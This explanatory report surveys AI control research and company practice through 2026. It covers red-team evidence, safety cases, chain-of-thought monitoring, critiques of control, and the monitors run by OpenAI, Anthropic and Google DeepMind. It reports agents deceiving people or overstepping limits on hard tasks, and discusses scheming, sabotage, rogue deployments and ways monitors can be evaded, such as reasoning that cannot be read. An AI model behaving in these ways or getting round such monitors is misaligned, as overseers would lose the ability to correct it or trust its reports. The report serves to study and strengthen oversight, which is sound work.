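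Suppose the red team makes 300 attempts and they all fail. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Even 1% might be too high if thousands of copies of the model could try.

The result also applies only to attempts like the 300 in the test, made under similar conditions. A more capable model might think of something the red team missed. Reviewers may be more careful during an exercise than at the end of an ordinary week, and another department may have connected its agents to a tool the monitor can't see.

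Earlier control researchers mostly looked for safeguards that would withstand the best strategies known to human experts. UK AISI thinks near-term models are unlikely to come up with strategies that good, so companies could save money by designing safeguards around what their models can actually do. But this ties the result even more closely to one model, and the company would have to measure each new model's limits before relying on those limits.

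The tests can be dangerous too. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model under test can harm organisations that have nothing to do with developing, testing or hosting it. In normal use, a safeguard might stop an agent at the first sign of trouble, but evaluators may want to see what the agent does next, so they need to observe it without exposing anyone else to harm. The paper's suggestions include nested layers of containment and a coordinated way to shut everything down.

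A safety case has to state precisely what "safe" means, as UK AISI explains. The institute has sketched one for a hypothetical agent that works inside an AI company and might leak sensitive data. The case depends on three claims:

- The red team has brought out the model's full ability to steal data.
- The safeguards work at least as well in real use as they did in testing.
- The developers are cautious when they use the test results to predict the chance of a leak.

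The 300 failed attempts wouldn't establish any of these claims. For example, the company would need separate evidence that the stand-in model was as capable as the real one and that the monitor covered the same kinds of work outside the test.

Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, say that engineers in such industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. They object that AI safety cases tend to focus on the decision to deploy a finished model and to rely on the developer not having found problems with it. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. Without a history of such decisions, a safety case can become "paper safety", a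 bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to control, because AI developers can't yet design a model's goals as engineers design a wing. But the criticism applies fully to the permissions, logs and shutdown procedures around the model, which developers can design. A company should plan these safeguards before the model is ready and update the safety case while the model is in use. If the company gives the code agent a new tool or cuts the time reviewers spend on each change, it can no longer assume that the safeguards work as well as they did in testing.

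## How far can control be relied on as AI becomes more capable?

Redwood Research doesn't expect even well-tested safeguards to work indefinitely. It thinks companies will eventually build models that no affordable set of safeguards can control, and that control evaluations will also stop being reliable. A company could therefore fail to notice when its safeguards are no longer enough.

### The range control is meant for

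Redwood Research intends control for models that are "very dangerous" and "transformatively useful" but not yet "uncontrollable". A model is very dangerous if, without safeguards, it could cause an existential catastrophe. It is transformatively useful if it could greatly reduce the risk from later AI, probably by speeding up research and development by a large factor, perhaps 30. It is uncontrollable if it is so good at evading safeguards or sabotaging evaluations that controlling it is infeasible.

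AI models will probably become more dangerous as they become more useful. A model that speeds up safety research thirtyfold has to make complicated plans, write software and understand its own situation, and these abilities would also help it survive outside the company and gain power.

It is harder to show that there will be a gap before models become uncontrollable. Redwood argued that evading careful safeguards would probably take ability far beyond the human level, enough to quickly do things a human team couldn't do or understand in months. The relevant abilities are hacking, persuasion and manipulating scientific results, rather than, say, playing Go. Redwood thought companies could build very useful models without making them wildly superhuman at any of these. It admitted that the rest of its optimism was hard to justify briefly and came mostly from thinking through many cases.

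Hacking already looks like the most worrying of the three. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, is the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Skilled human teams can do this too, so Astra doesn't necessarily meet Redwood's much higher standard. But the field started with GPT-4, and the safeguards around a model like Astra have to withstand an expert attacker.

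Beyond the human level, the number of AI agents also starts to matter. In *Option control*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers what happens if people depend on many AI agents to keep order. The agents could take over together even if none could do so alone, and it would be hard to stop superintelligent agents from coordinating. Carlsmith thinks such arguments have led alignment researchers to neglect restrictions on what AI systems can do, even though these remain promising for systems at or somewhat above the human level.

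CSET is less sure where the limit is. It thinks control might falter against agents that are very good at hacking and strategy, and that evaluators may struggle to tell when this has happened, partly because the red teams have only human abilities.

### What to do with the time

The main use of this range is to have AI do work that makes later AI safer. Redwood Research borrows a list of such work from the AI strategy writer Holden Karnofsky. The list includes alignment research, finding and fixing security holes, detecting other misaligned systems, and checking that countries or companies keep their agreements.

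Companies could also use the time to gather evidence. If they catch a model attempting sabotage, researchers can study a real case of misalignment, and governments can act on more than a theoretical argument. Controlled models could help produce this evidence, for instance by running experiments that make the risks clear to people outside the field.

Redwood also argues that a company wouldn't need much stronger AI to make good use of the period. Suppose setting up the safeguards takes three months, and making all earlier human work obsolete would take 30 years of research at the normal speed. An AI that speeds up research 30 times would do it in one year, or 15 months including the set-up. An AI that speeds up research 3,000 times would need about four days, but the company would still spend three months on the set-up. Speeding up research another 100 times would therefore make the whole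 project only about five times faster, and the AI would be much more dangerous. Redwood assumes the set-up time is the same for both AIs, but a more powerful one would probably need better safeguards, so the real gain could be even smaller.

The period in which models are both useful and controllable may be too short for this work. Redwood guessed in its founding essay that if companies develop AI as fast as they can, the gap between useful and uncontrollable models could be as short as six months or a year. It hoped that the leading developers would hold off on building uncontrollable models for several years, while still building ones they could control. It also expected them to have a lead of one to three years before other developers' AI created serious risks. Safeguards alone can't create this delay, but evidence that they are about to fail might help persuade a company to wait.

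### When the overseers are weaker

Control relies on AI monitors that are too weak to scheme. A central assumption, according to Redwood Research, is that GPT-4 was too weak to do so. Redwood would be much more pessimistic about control if every model more capable than GPT-3 were secretly working against its developers.

As the agents improve, a weak monitor might still follow ordinary code but miss the effects of a change that only a specialist would understand. Before switching to a stronger monitor, the company has to establish that the new monitor isn't scheming either. On its *AI Control* page, Redwood expects ruling out scheming to become harder as models get better at recognising tests and reasoning strategically. It rightly concludes that limiting the damage from untrustworthy models will matter more, but the same trend also makes that damage harder to limit.

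A company can partly compensate by giving its overseers more time, better tools and more people. This works only if they can respond before the harm is done. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith points out that an overseer who would recognise every dangerous action may still be too slow if the AI takes many of them quickly. The company can also keep its strongest models away from work that is especially hard to check. That is probably the safest choice, but it rules out some of the safety research the company wanted the models for.

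### Reasoning that people can read

Monitors have so far had one big advantage over the agents they watch because they can read the agents' reasoning. A language model does only a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so it generally can't solve a long problem without writing down intermediate steps and reading them back.

Serious sabotage would usually take hard reasoning to plan, so some of the planning should appear in a model's chain of thought. Shah and Farquhar call this case for monitoring the "necessity argument". By contrast, a model's explanation of an easy answer can be misleading because the model didn't need the explanation to find the answer. Google DeepMind's researchers tested the argument and found that models struggled to evade monitors when they needed their chain of thought to do the task. The argument doesn't guarantee that people can understand the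 chain of thought, but they usually can, because models learn from human writing and tend to reason in ordinary language.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, break this kind of monitoring into five conditions:

- The model has to write out its reasoning to do complex work.
- People can read what it writes.
- The text reflects the reasoning the model actually used.
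- The monitor recognises harmful behaviour when it reads about it.
- Reading the text reveals more than watching the model's actions would.

Researchers call this monitoring fragile because a company could lose it accidentally or give it up for better performance. A model that reasons in internal numbers, without turning each step into words, might be faster and more capable. Davies and Bearman know of no leading model confirmed to work entirely this way, but they think competition could push companies towards it. The press has reported that Astra uses a "looped" design, which lets a model do more reasoning before it writes anything. OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed the reports.

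Even without a new design, a model's written reasoning can become less useful. It can drift away from ordinary English, and OpenAI added plain-language translations when it published extracts of its agents' reasoning from one case of misbehaviour. Models may also learn to control what they write. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had found that models were bad at this, and it welcomed the result in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

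In September, about six months later, the company reported that Astra could control its chain of thought much better than earlier models, and described "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Astra can also do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. The other leading companies have reported smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its chain of thought than an earlier version. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its past models, but found that its reasoning was still readable and that, after adjusting for length, the model had no more control over it than past models had over theirs.

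These findings don't show that Astra is hiding anything in normal use. OpenAI got its most worrying results by instructing the model to evade its monitors, and it found no sign of messages concealed in innocent-looking text. It also considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This drop is encouraging if the monitors were equally good at catching misbehaviour in both models. But if they relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning revealed less.

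### If the reasoning becomes unreadable

Google's safety framework, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute in 2025, treated automated monitoring of a model's explicit reasoning as an effective first safeguard against models that might undermine human control. If that monitoring stops working, Google DeepMind's safety team would fall back on the safeguards in its AI Control Roadmap. According to eWeek's *Google DeepMind Roadmap Sets Security Controls for AI Agents* (2026), these include monitoring agents inside Google, limiting their access and blocking harmful actions.

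The team's interpretability researchers are also preparing for models that don't reason in readable text. They have studied DiffusionGemma, a model that produces text by refining a whole passage, partly to set a standard for judging how transparent such designs are. One measure they use is "opaque serial depth", roughly the longest sequence of steps a model can complete before its reasoning must pass through something people can read. In its *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability*, Redwood Research asks AI companies to report this measure regularly and have outsiders verify it. That would at least give some warning, because a company can calculate the measure from a model's design before the model misbehaves.

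Falling back on control may help less than expected, because much of control also relies on readable reasoning. At *ControlConf 2026*, the researcher Aryan Bhatt argued that without it many current techniques would become obsolete or need substantial changes. Redwood Research's founding essay explained that a model able to reason at length in private might think of plans that the red team missed, and that its abilities would be harder to measure and its behaviour harder to monitor. Redwood still thinks control could work despite a good deal of hidden reasoning. It is much more worried about copies of a model exchanging messages that nobody can read, since preventing them from coordinating would then be "virtually impossible".

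A company can already measure how much it would lose without access to an agent's reasoning, by comparing a monitor that sees only the agent's actions with one that also reads its reasoning. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published such comparisons, but with such different tasks and methods that the companies are hard to compare. If the gap between the two monitors is large, Google DeepMind's fallback will need much better monitoring of actions before the company has to depend on it.

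### The case against control research

All this assumes that scheming models are the main danger in the period when control works, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025).

Wentworth starts with a simple two-stage model of the future. In the first stage, AI is roughly as capable as people and very useful for research. In the second, superintelligence arrives and is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone has already solved some hard alignment problems. Most of the danger is in the second stage, so the early AI's one important job is to help solve those problems. Stopping it from attacking anyone does not solve them.

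In the failure Wentworth considers most typical, an early AI that isn't scheming produces "slop", research that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. People have trouble noticing the errors because they can't safely build a superintelligence to test the research on. The company believes it has a solution, goes ahead, and discovers the mistake too late, if at all.

There are many variations. The AI might flatter the researchers by finding clever arguments for their favourite ideas. They could ask it to criticise its own proposal and get criticism that sounds convincing but misses the fatal flaw. They might correctly establish that it isn't scheming, but wrongly infer from this that its research is sound. Or the safety team might find a good solution that the rest of the company simplifies until it no longer works. Wentworth thinks some of these are unlikely but that together they far outweigh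 successful scheming by early AI. He considers 2–20% a sensible range for the chance of such scheming.

Wentworth doesn't think adding more stages helps, because each generation of AI would have to help align the next one. He also doesn't expect lessons from controlling early AI to carry over to superintelligence, because control researchers mostly don't expect that either. Even reading the chain of thought might not carry over. If a future model's reasoning were as long as the records of an entire society, nobody could read much of it, and the words might be a poor guide to its effects. Wentworth compares this to a charity that constantly discusses reducing poverty while its work does something quite different.

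One commenter assumed a 10% risk of catastrophe from early AI and a 99% risk from later AI, which leaves a 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9% chance of getting through both stages. If an extra billion dollars spent on control halved the early risk to 5%, that chance would rise to 0.95%. If the same money spent on alignment reduced the later risk to 98%, it would rise to 1.8%. The commenter concluded that both are worth funding, which may be right, but on these numbers spending on alignment improves the chance of getting through by 18 times as much.

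The ratio depends heavily on the 99% figure for the later risk. The commenter assumed that a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of survival in whichever stage it goes to. If the later risk were 50%, the chance of getting through both stages would start at 45%. Spending on control would raise it to 47.5%, and spending on alignment would raise it to 60%, a gain only six times as large. The case for control gets stronger as the two risks get closer, or if control research is much easier than alignment research, as its supporters believe.

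### The replies

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood called Wentworth's account of control's limitations reasonable, but didn't accept that control should get less than about 20% of safety research effort. He replied that stopping early schemers from escaping or sabotaging research on a massive scale is good in almost any scenario. The two could still agree on practical questions, since one 2026 estimate found only 5–6% of technical safety researchers working on control. Such agreement wouldn't settle whether scheming is as likely as Shlegeris thinks.

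He also counts getting useful research from a scheming AI as part of control, although the field had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes. He doesn't count getting good research from an AI that isn't scheming, the problem Wentworth cares about most. This matches Redwood's later view that control does little about sloppy work.

A better reply is that the two problems make each other worse. If bad research is hard to recognise when the AI is honest, it is harder to recognise when the AI is making it bad on purpose. Wentworth accepted this in principle but thought early AI was unlikely to scheme competently enough for it to be the main obstacle. He suggested one possible reason, that looking at the chain of thought might still work well enough. That assumption has become less safe since OpenAI's report on Astra, so at least one part of the case against control is weaker than in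 early 2025.

Some supporters of control also reject the two-stage picture. They want early AI to help build successors that are trustworthy and competent enough to take over safety research from people, but still well short of superintelligent. Early AI then wouldn't need to solve the alignment of superintelligence itself. Checking that such a successor is at least as trustworthy as a human researcher should be easier than checking a theory about superintelligence. But it could still be very hard, and a company under pressure might accept a poor check, so Wentworth's worry still applies on a smaller scale.

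Another objection in the thread was that companies would use controlled AI to build superintelligence at least as eagerly as they used it for safety. Shlegeris replied that this objection applies to anything that gives AI developers more options once AI progress starts to speed up, though that doesn't make it wrong, and that control was never meant to be a complete plan. Control may also help safety research more than capabilities research, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure, so a schemer could more easily do bad work on alignment without anyone noticing. However, it isn't clear that a schemer would want to hold back safety research in particular, since a later superintelligence might be as dangerous to the schemer as to people.

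About eight months after the first exchange, Wentworth wrote that the two had identified their real disagreement but hadn't debated it. They disagreed about how likely early scheming was and how hard it would be to fix. Neither has shown the other to be wrong. Wentworth makes a strong case against relying on control alone, but a much weaker one for doing without it, because his preferred use of early AI also goes better if the AI isn't sabotaging the work.

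### Would control hide the warning signs?

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, worries in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025) that control could keep the public from recognizing the danger of AI. If a fairly weak AI escaped and caused visible damage, society would probably defeat it and then take the danger seriously. But if control stopped it inside the company, the public might hear only that the safety systems had worked as designed. Kulveit compares control to a dam that holds back small floods. People feel safe and build close to the river, so a large flood does more damage than it would have without the dam.

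A supporter of control answered that the most dangerous early misbehaviour wouldn't be visible from outside the company. If an AI secretly sabotaged research or ran copies of itself on the company's computers, only the company could catch it. Escape is the main exception, but the supporter doubted that an escaped AI would do much obvious damage unless it had a good chance of winning, and by then the warning would come too late.

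Kulveit replied that it matters who sees the evidence. A safety team that catches a model misbehaving may not be able to make its company stop, and aviation became safer partly because crashes were public. This is a reason for companies to report what their safeguards catch, but not a good reason to have weaker safeguards, which would mean accepting real harm in the hope that people draw the right lesson from it.

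### Power and the welfare of AI systems

Control tools also strengthen whoever holds them. If a company can get reliable work from an AI that doesn't share its goals, so can a dictator, and AI that is safer to use is more profitable to build. The usual reply is that alignment has the same problem, because an AI that wants what its owner wants is useful to a bad owner too. Control can also apply to the people in charge. Redwood Research suggests checking that staff follow the safeguards, although the head of the company might control those checks. At *ControlConf 2026*, Tanya Verma of the company Tinfoil described secure hardware that would let outsiders audit a company's AI without seeing its confidential work. Such audits would help only if someone outside the company had the power to act on the findings.

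The moral objection is that if AI systems have interests that matter, watching and confining huge numbers of them to make them work could be a serious wrong. One critic in the discussion of Wentworth's essay called it a potential "moral horror", though one that might be tolerable if it saved the world. A Redwood researcher sympathised but thought the actual techniques weren't a problem unless it is wrong to frustrate an AI's wish to take over. The researcher wanted companies to find out what their models prefer and satisfy those preferences where they can, for example by storing a model to compensate it later.

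The researcher agreed that it would be bad if a model still didn't want to work on any terms the company could offer, but didn't think control made this notably worse. The second claim is harder to accept because the researcher also said that control weakens the AI's bargaining position. A company that can safely make an unwilling model work has less reason to offer it anything. Promises of compensation would be more credible if someone other than the company could enforce them.

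## What have AI companies put into practice?

People debating control mostly assume that a company has safeguards and keeps them running. In mid-2025 there was almost no public evidence that any company did. By December 2026 there was a fair amount, mostly about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of it comes from the companies themselves, and the most useful outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

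### Four states of a safeguard

A company that says it "has" a safeguard might mean a paragraph in a policy or a system that has withstood determined attacks. A safeguard can be in one of four states:

- Researchers have proposed it, and perhaps tried it in an experiment.
- A company has announced it, by saying that it will use the safeguard now or once its models reach some threshold.
- The safeguard is running on the company's real agents.
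- The company has hardened it, by testing it under realistic and hostile conditions and repairing it until it works reliably.

A published policy shows that a company has announced a safeguard. Evidence that the safeguard is running has to include which agents it covers and what happens to its warnings, and preferably an example of something it caught. Hardening the safeguard requires testing it with simulated attacks, fixing the weaknesses they reveal, and testing it again, because the fixes can fail too.

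A safeguard can also move back down this scale. If a company hardens a monitor against one model and then adopts a more capable one, the monitor is still running, but nobody knows whether it is still reliable. A company may also run a good monitor on its coding agents and none on its experiments, so rating whole companies on this scale makes little sense. Companies also keep some of their security work private, sometimes for good reason, so public evidence can show only the minimum a company has done.

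### The starting point in 2025

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for control plans and working safeguards at Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. It found an "early sketch" of a plan at Google DeepMind and no plan at the other six. For implemented safeguards, it listed "None found" for all seven companies.

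Three of the companies had promised measures close to AI control in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on the risks they test for and the safeguards they will apply in response. Anthropic promised that once AI could fully automate the work of junior AI researchers, the company would identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels, for example through monitoring. Google DeepMind wrote that developers should carry out control evaluations and build a safety case showing that a model was safe enough to deploy even if it was trying to undermine human control.

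OpenAI's framework had the most detail. It required strong safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment of any model that reached the "High" level of cybersecurity capability. It gave four examples of safeguards, without committing OpenAI to any of them: AI monitors that watch for harmful actions or scheming, human approval of actions, reasoning that people can read and trust, and an uneditable log that monitors check afterwards. Astra's "Critical" rating in September 2026 is above "High", so if OpenAI kept the rule, it applied by then at the latest.

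Promises like these let a company put off using a safeguard until its models are dangerous enough to need it. The company then has to notice when its models become that dangerous and have the safeguard ready by then. A safeguard that nobody has run before is unlikely to be reliable at first.

Companies could have been running monitors without telling anyone, so "None found" doesn't mean that they had nothing. But the Future of Life Institute's view had changed little by December, when its *AI Safety Index* (2025) covered eight companies and concluded that their talk of existential risk had not yet led to credible internal monitoring and control. The institute's survey of companies for the index had 34 questions, of which only 3 were about internal deployment and 16 were about whistleblowing policies.

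Most of the evidence that companies use AI control dates from 2026. The table shows how far each safeguard had progressed, based on what was public in early December.

| Company | Safeguard | State | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monitoring of internal agents and training | Running, with tests and repairs under way | December 2026 |
| OpenAI | Central system for halting a model | Running | November 2026 |
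| OpenAI | Safety cases | In early use, short of the standard OpenAI is aiming for | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Monitoring of internal agents | Running, but an outside tester found weaknesses | March 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Monitoring, access limits and blocking | Announced, and partly running | June 2026 |
| Meta | Any control safeguard | No public plan in 2025, and a failing grade for disclosure in 2026 | August 2026 |
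| DeepSeek, xAI, Zhipu AI | Any control safeguard | No public plan | July 2025 |

The evidence doesn't show that any of these safeguards is hardened. OpenAI's monitoring is probably the closest, because the company has described how it tests the system and how it has extended it.

### OpenAI

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents that its own staff use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the monitor covers "standard internal deployments". After an agent finishes a session, the monitor, built with GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the agent's actions and reasoning. It looks for behaviour that doesn't fit the user's intentions or breaks the company's security rules, and sends suspicious cases to people.

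This safeguard was clearly running, but it worked after the fact, so if an agent deleted a database during a session, the monitor could help explain the loss but not prevent it. The word "standard" also doesn't make clear how much of OpenAI's work the system left out.

OpenAI reported that its monitor for internal coding agents had flagged every case employees had independently reported, as well as others. In the discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a commenter called this a low bar, because employees report what they happen to notice. The commenter added that if a monitor hasn't been tested against deliberate evasion, serious misbehaviour might appear rare only because the monitor misses it. A reply, apparently from someone who worked on the post, said that a model would first have to think of a way to evade the monitor. The monitor would probably detect this planning,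 because OpenAI's models seemed unable to control what they wrote in their chains of thought.

That was a fair answer in March, but OpenAI's findings about Astra undercut it in September.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system, still being built, with four automated layers followed by a human response. The first layer uses activation probes, small detectors that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. Next come an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. Presumably the cheaper checks come first because investigating every action would cost too much. OpenAI wants people to be able to step in before an incident gets worse, which is more ambitious than reviewing sessions after they end.

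The probes could make up for some of what OpenAI lost with Astra, because they don't depend on what the model writes. But they are a form of interpretability, which Redwood Research doesn't accept as evidence of safety in a control evaluation.

OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. It also uses red teams and audits current internal traffic, which can reveal misbehaviour that the monitors missed. This work is meant to harden the system, but a company can do a lot of it and still have an unreliable monitor.

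One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing the system and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates* for October 2026. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as Astra. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for good results. A model in training may write and run code just as it would for an employee, so a company that monitors only its employees' agents can miss much of what its models do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists monitoring during training and internal deployment among the company's current methods.

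Gaps in coverage may be common. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported a complaint from Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who had written a paper on the intelligence explosion with leading researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that, many times, "internal safeguards have not been deployed". People who work with company researchers are well placed to hear about such cases, but "many times" is imprecise. The complaint could also apply to a company that has good monitors but doesn't use them on its newest models or its experiments.

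OpenAI has made some of its safety improvements after failures in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained for long-running tasks, which the company had used internally on a limited basis. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. The company built new tests, improved the model's alignment on long tasks and gave users more control over it. It also began monitoring whole trajectories, meaning the full sequence of a model's actions, since each step may look harmless by itself. OpenAI then restored limited access.

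This is roughly how hardening should work. But OpenAI could learn from these failures because it noticed them, and a scheming model would try to fail in ways that nobody notices.

### Stopping a model and making the case for it

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, also describes what happens when monitoring isn't enough. It sets out sandboxes for models still in research, close monitoring for models that staff use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Frontier training has no live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the containment. This allows many tests with little effort, but the company has to trust those models to report every flaw they find.

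A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In that time, the 2,000 coding agents in the earlier example would propose about eight changes. But if a monitor takes an hour to flag an agent and a person takes another hour to order the halt, the speed of the halt hardly matters.

Safety cases are at an earlier stage. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI called matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework.

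By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model could move from research to staff use, and another before release. It is unclear whether this process would stop a model that the company badly wanted to use, and only a case where it did would be good evidence that it can.

### Anthropic

In March 2026, METR reported that one of its researchers had spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model and had found several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring and security systems. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, much as they would read a model's chain of thought. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

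OpenAI made much the same argument in March, and it holds as long as models have to plan in writing. It may have held longer at Anthropic, whose models changed less in this respect than OpenAI's. But it means Anthropic's safety depended partly on a limitation of its models. The monitors were running, but a skilled person could get past them.

Anthropic also writes reports on the risks from its own models, a step towards the promise in its 2025 framework. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of four of these reports, on subjects such as sabotage, automated AI research and misalignment in high-stakes settings. An outside reviewer can find mistakes in a company's argument and make it harder for the company to ignore awkward evidence, but reviewing a written argument doesn't test the safeguards by attacking them.

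METR's list of publications up to early November 2026 includes one hostile test of internal monitoring at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, but no repeat of either and no such test at Google or Meta. Without a repeat, people outside Anthropic and OpenAI have little way to tell how well the repairs worked.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The work at Anthropic contributed to a larger project, METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared private information, including how they used the models internally. METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

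METR asked what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether an attempt would succeed despite the safeguards. The last two questions correspond to the two numbers in the formula for risk, although METR didn't reduce its answers to a single figure.

The agents were already doing significant engineering work. When progress was easy to check, they could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In one benchmark, agents had to recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, which are the abilities they would need most to get around a company's safeguards. These weaknesses still made control somewhat easier in early 2026.

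To judge whether agents would try, METR collected incidents from public documents, private company reports and cheating in its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond its instructions and how much the agent had done to avoid detection. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or seem to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme measures to gain long-term power. This pattern looks more like fitness-seeking than scheming, though a monitor has to catch both.

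Monitoring systems in use had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and a capable attacker could defeat them. METR was fairly optimistic about monitoring the agents' written reasoning, because none of the companies' most capable models could reason at length without writing it down. The companies also stated that they hadn't deliberately trained the reasoning to look readable. Such training would have made it less trustworthy.

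METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. The agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months".

Both reassuring findings depend on the company already investigating. An active investigation can begin only after the monitors raise suspicion, and METR found their quality uneven. The report also covers February and March 2026, about half a year before Astra, and its optimistic conclusions about readable reasoning need to be checked again for each new model.

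The assessment's design may matter more in the long run than its first results. Most risk assessments examine one model when it is released to the public. METR examined whole companies, including models that only employees could use, and thinks outsiders could repeat this periodically. This approach suits control much better because an agent can do a lot inside a company before its public release.

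### Google DeepMind's roadmap

Google DeepMind published its AI Control Roadmap on 18 June 2026, eleven months after the sketch of July 2025. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) introduced the roadmap as a framework for building and managing the advanced AI that the company deploys within Google. It covers the agents in Google's own AI research organisation, among others. *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company published the plan partly to help other AI developers.

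Google gradually gives its AI agents more permissions as they show that they behave well, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*. For instance, a company might let a new agent read code before letting it edit any. This limits the damage a careless agent can do. It is less effective against a scheming agent that would behave well until it had the access it wanted, so Google's roadmap also includes AI supervisors that review agents' reasoning and actions.

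Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told Axios that alignment was still the first line of defence but needed several layers behind it. DeepMind said that truly dangerous agents didn't exist yet and that it was already putting parts of the roadmap in place. The roadmap as a whole therefore counts as an announced safeguard, though some of it is running.

Some evidence of monitoring in practice comes from Google, which analysed one million coding tasks and found that most of the flagged problems came from overzealous agents, not malicious ones. That fits what METR saw at the four companies. But the same result would be likely even if some agents were scheming, because overzealous agents don't hide what they do and are probably far more common. The analysis is therefore better evidence that Google can review its agents' work on a large scale than that none of them is malicious.

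Google DeepMind also warned that time was running out to set worldwide safety standards for agents. When a company publishes its plan, others can copy it and outsiders can hold the company to it. The next useful publication would report which parts of the plan are running, what share of Google's agents they cover, and how they performed against a red team.

### What the grades measure

Several organisations grade AI companies on safety, and the grades are low. In August 2026 Guidelight, an outside assessor, scored companies from 0 to 5 on each of six practices and gave no score above 3. Overall grades ranged from C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI to F for Meta.

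Guidelight scores public disclosure, so a low score doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. Meta received an F, for example, but it let METR examine its most capable internal model and gave METR private information. The grade is good evidence that Meta tells the public very little about these practices, but weaker evidence about what it does.

Meta did better in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), rising from sixth place to fourth. The two results are compatible because the index covers much more than control. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company can move up by improving its policies or openness in areas that have little to do with monitoring its own agents.

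Anthropic again had the highest overall grade and led five of the six categories. OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* gives Anthropic's grades as B+ for information sharing and B for governance. But no company got more than a C- for existential safety, the category closest to the concerns of control, which covers preparation for AI that could threaten humanity.

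DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI received failing grades. Those three companies and Alibaba had not answered the institute's survey. The reviewers relied mostly on public documents and used the survey to fill gaps, so it is hard to tell how much the failing grades reflect poor safety and how much they reflect missing information, though a company with good safeguards could easily clear this up by disclosing them.

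The index also goes out of date quickly. Its reviewers considered nothing published after 3 June 2026, so it leaves out Google DeepMind's roadmap, which came out 15 days later, and everything OpenAI disclosed in the autumn. eWeek points out that the grades are averages of expert opinions, not an audit of running systems.

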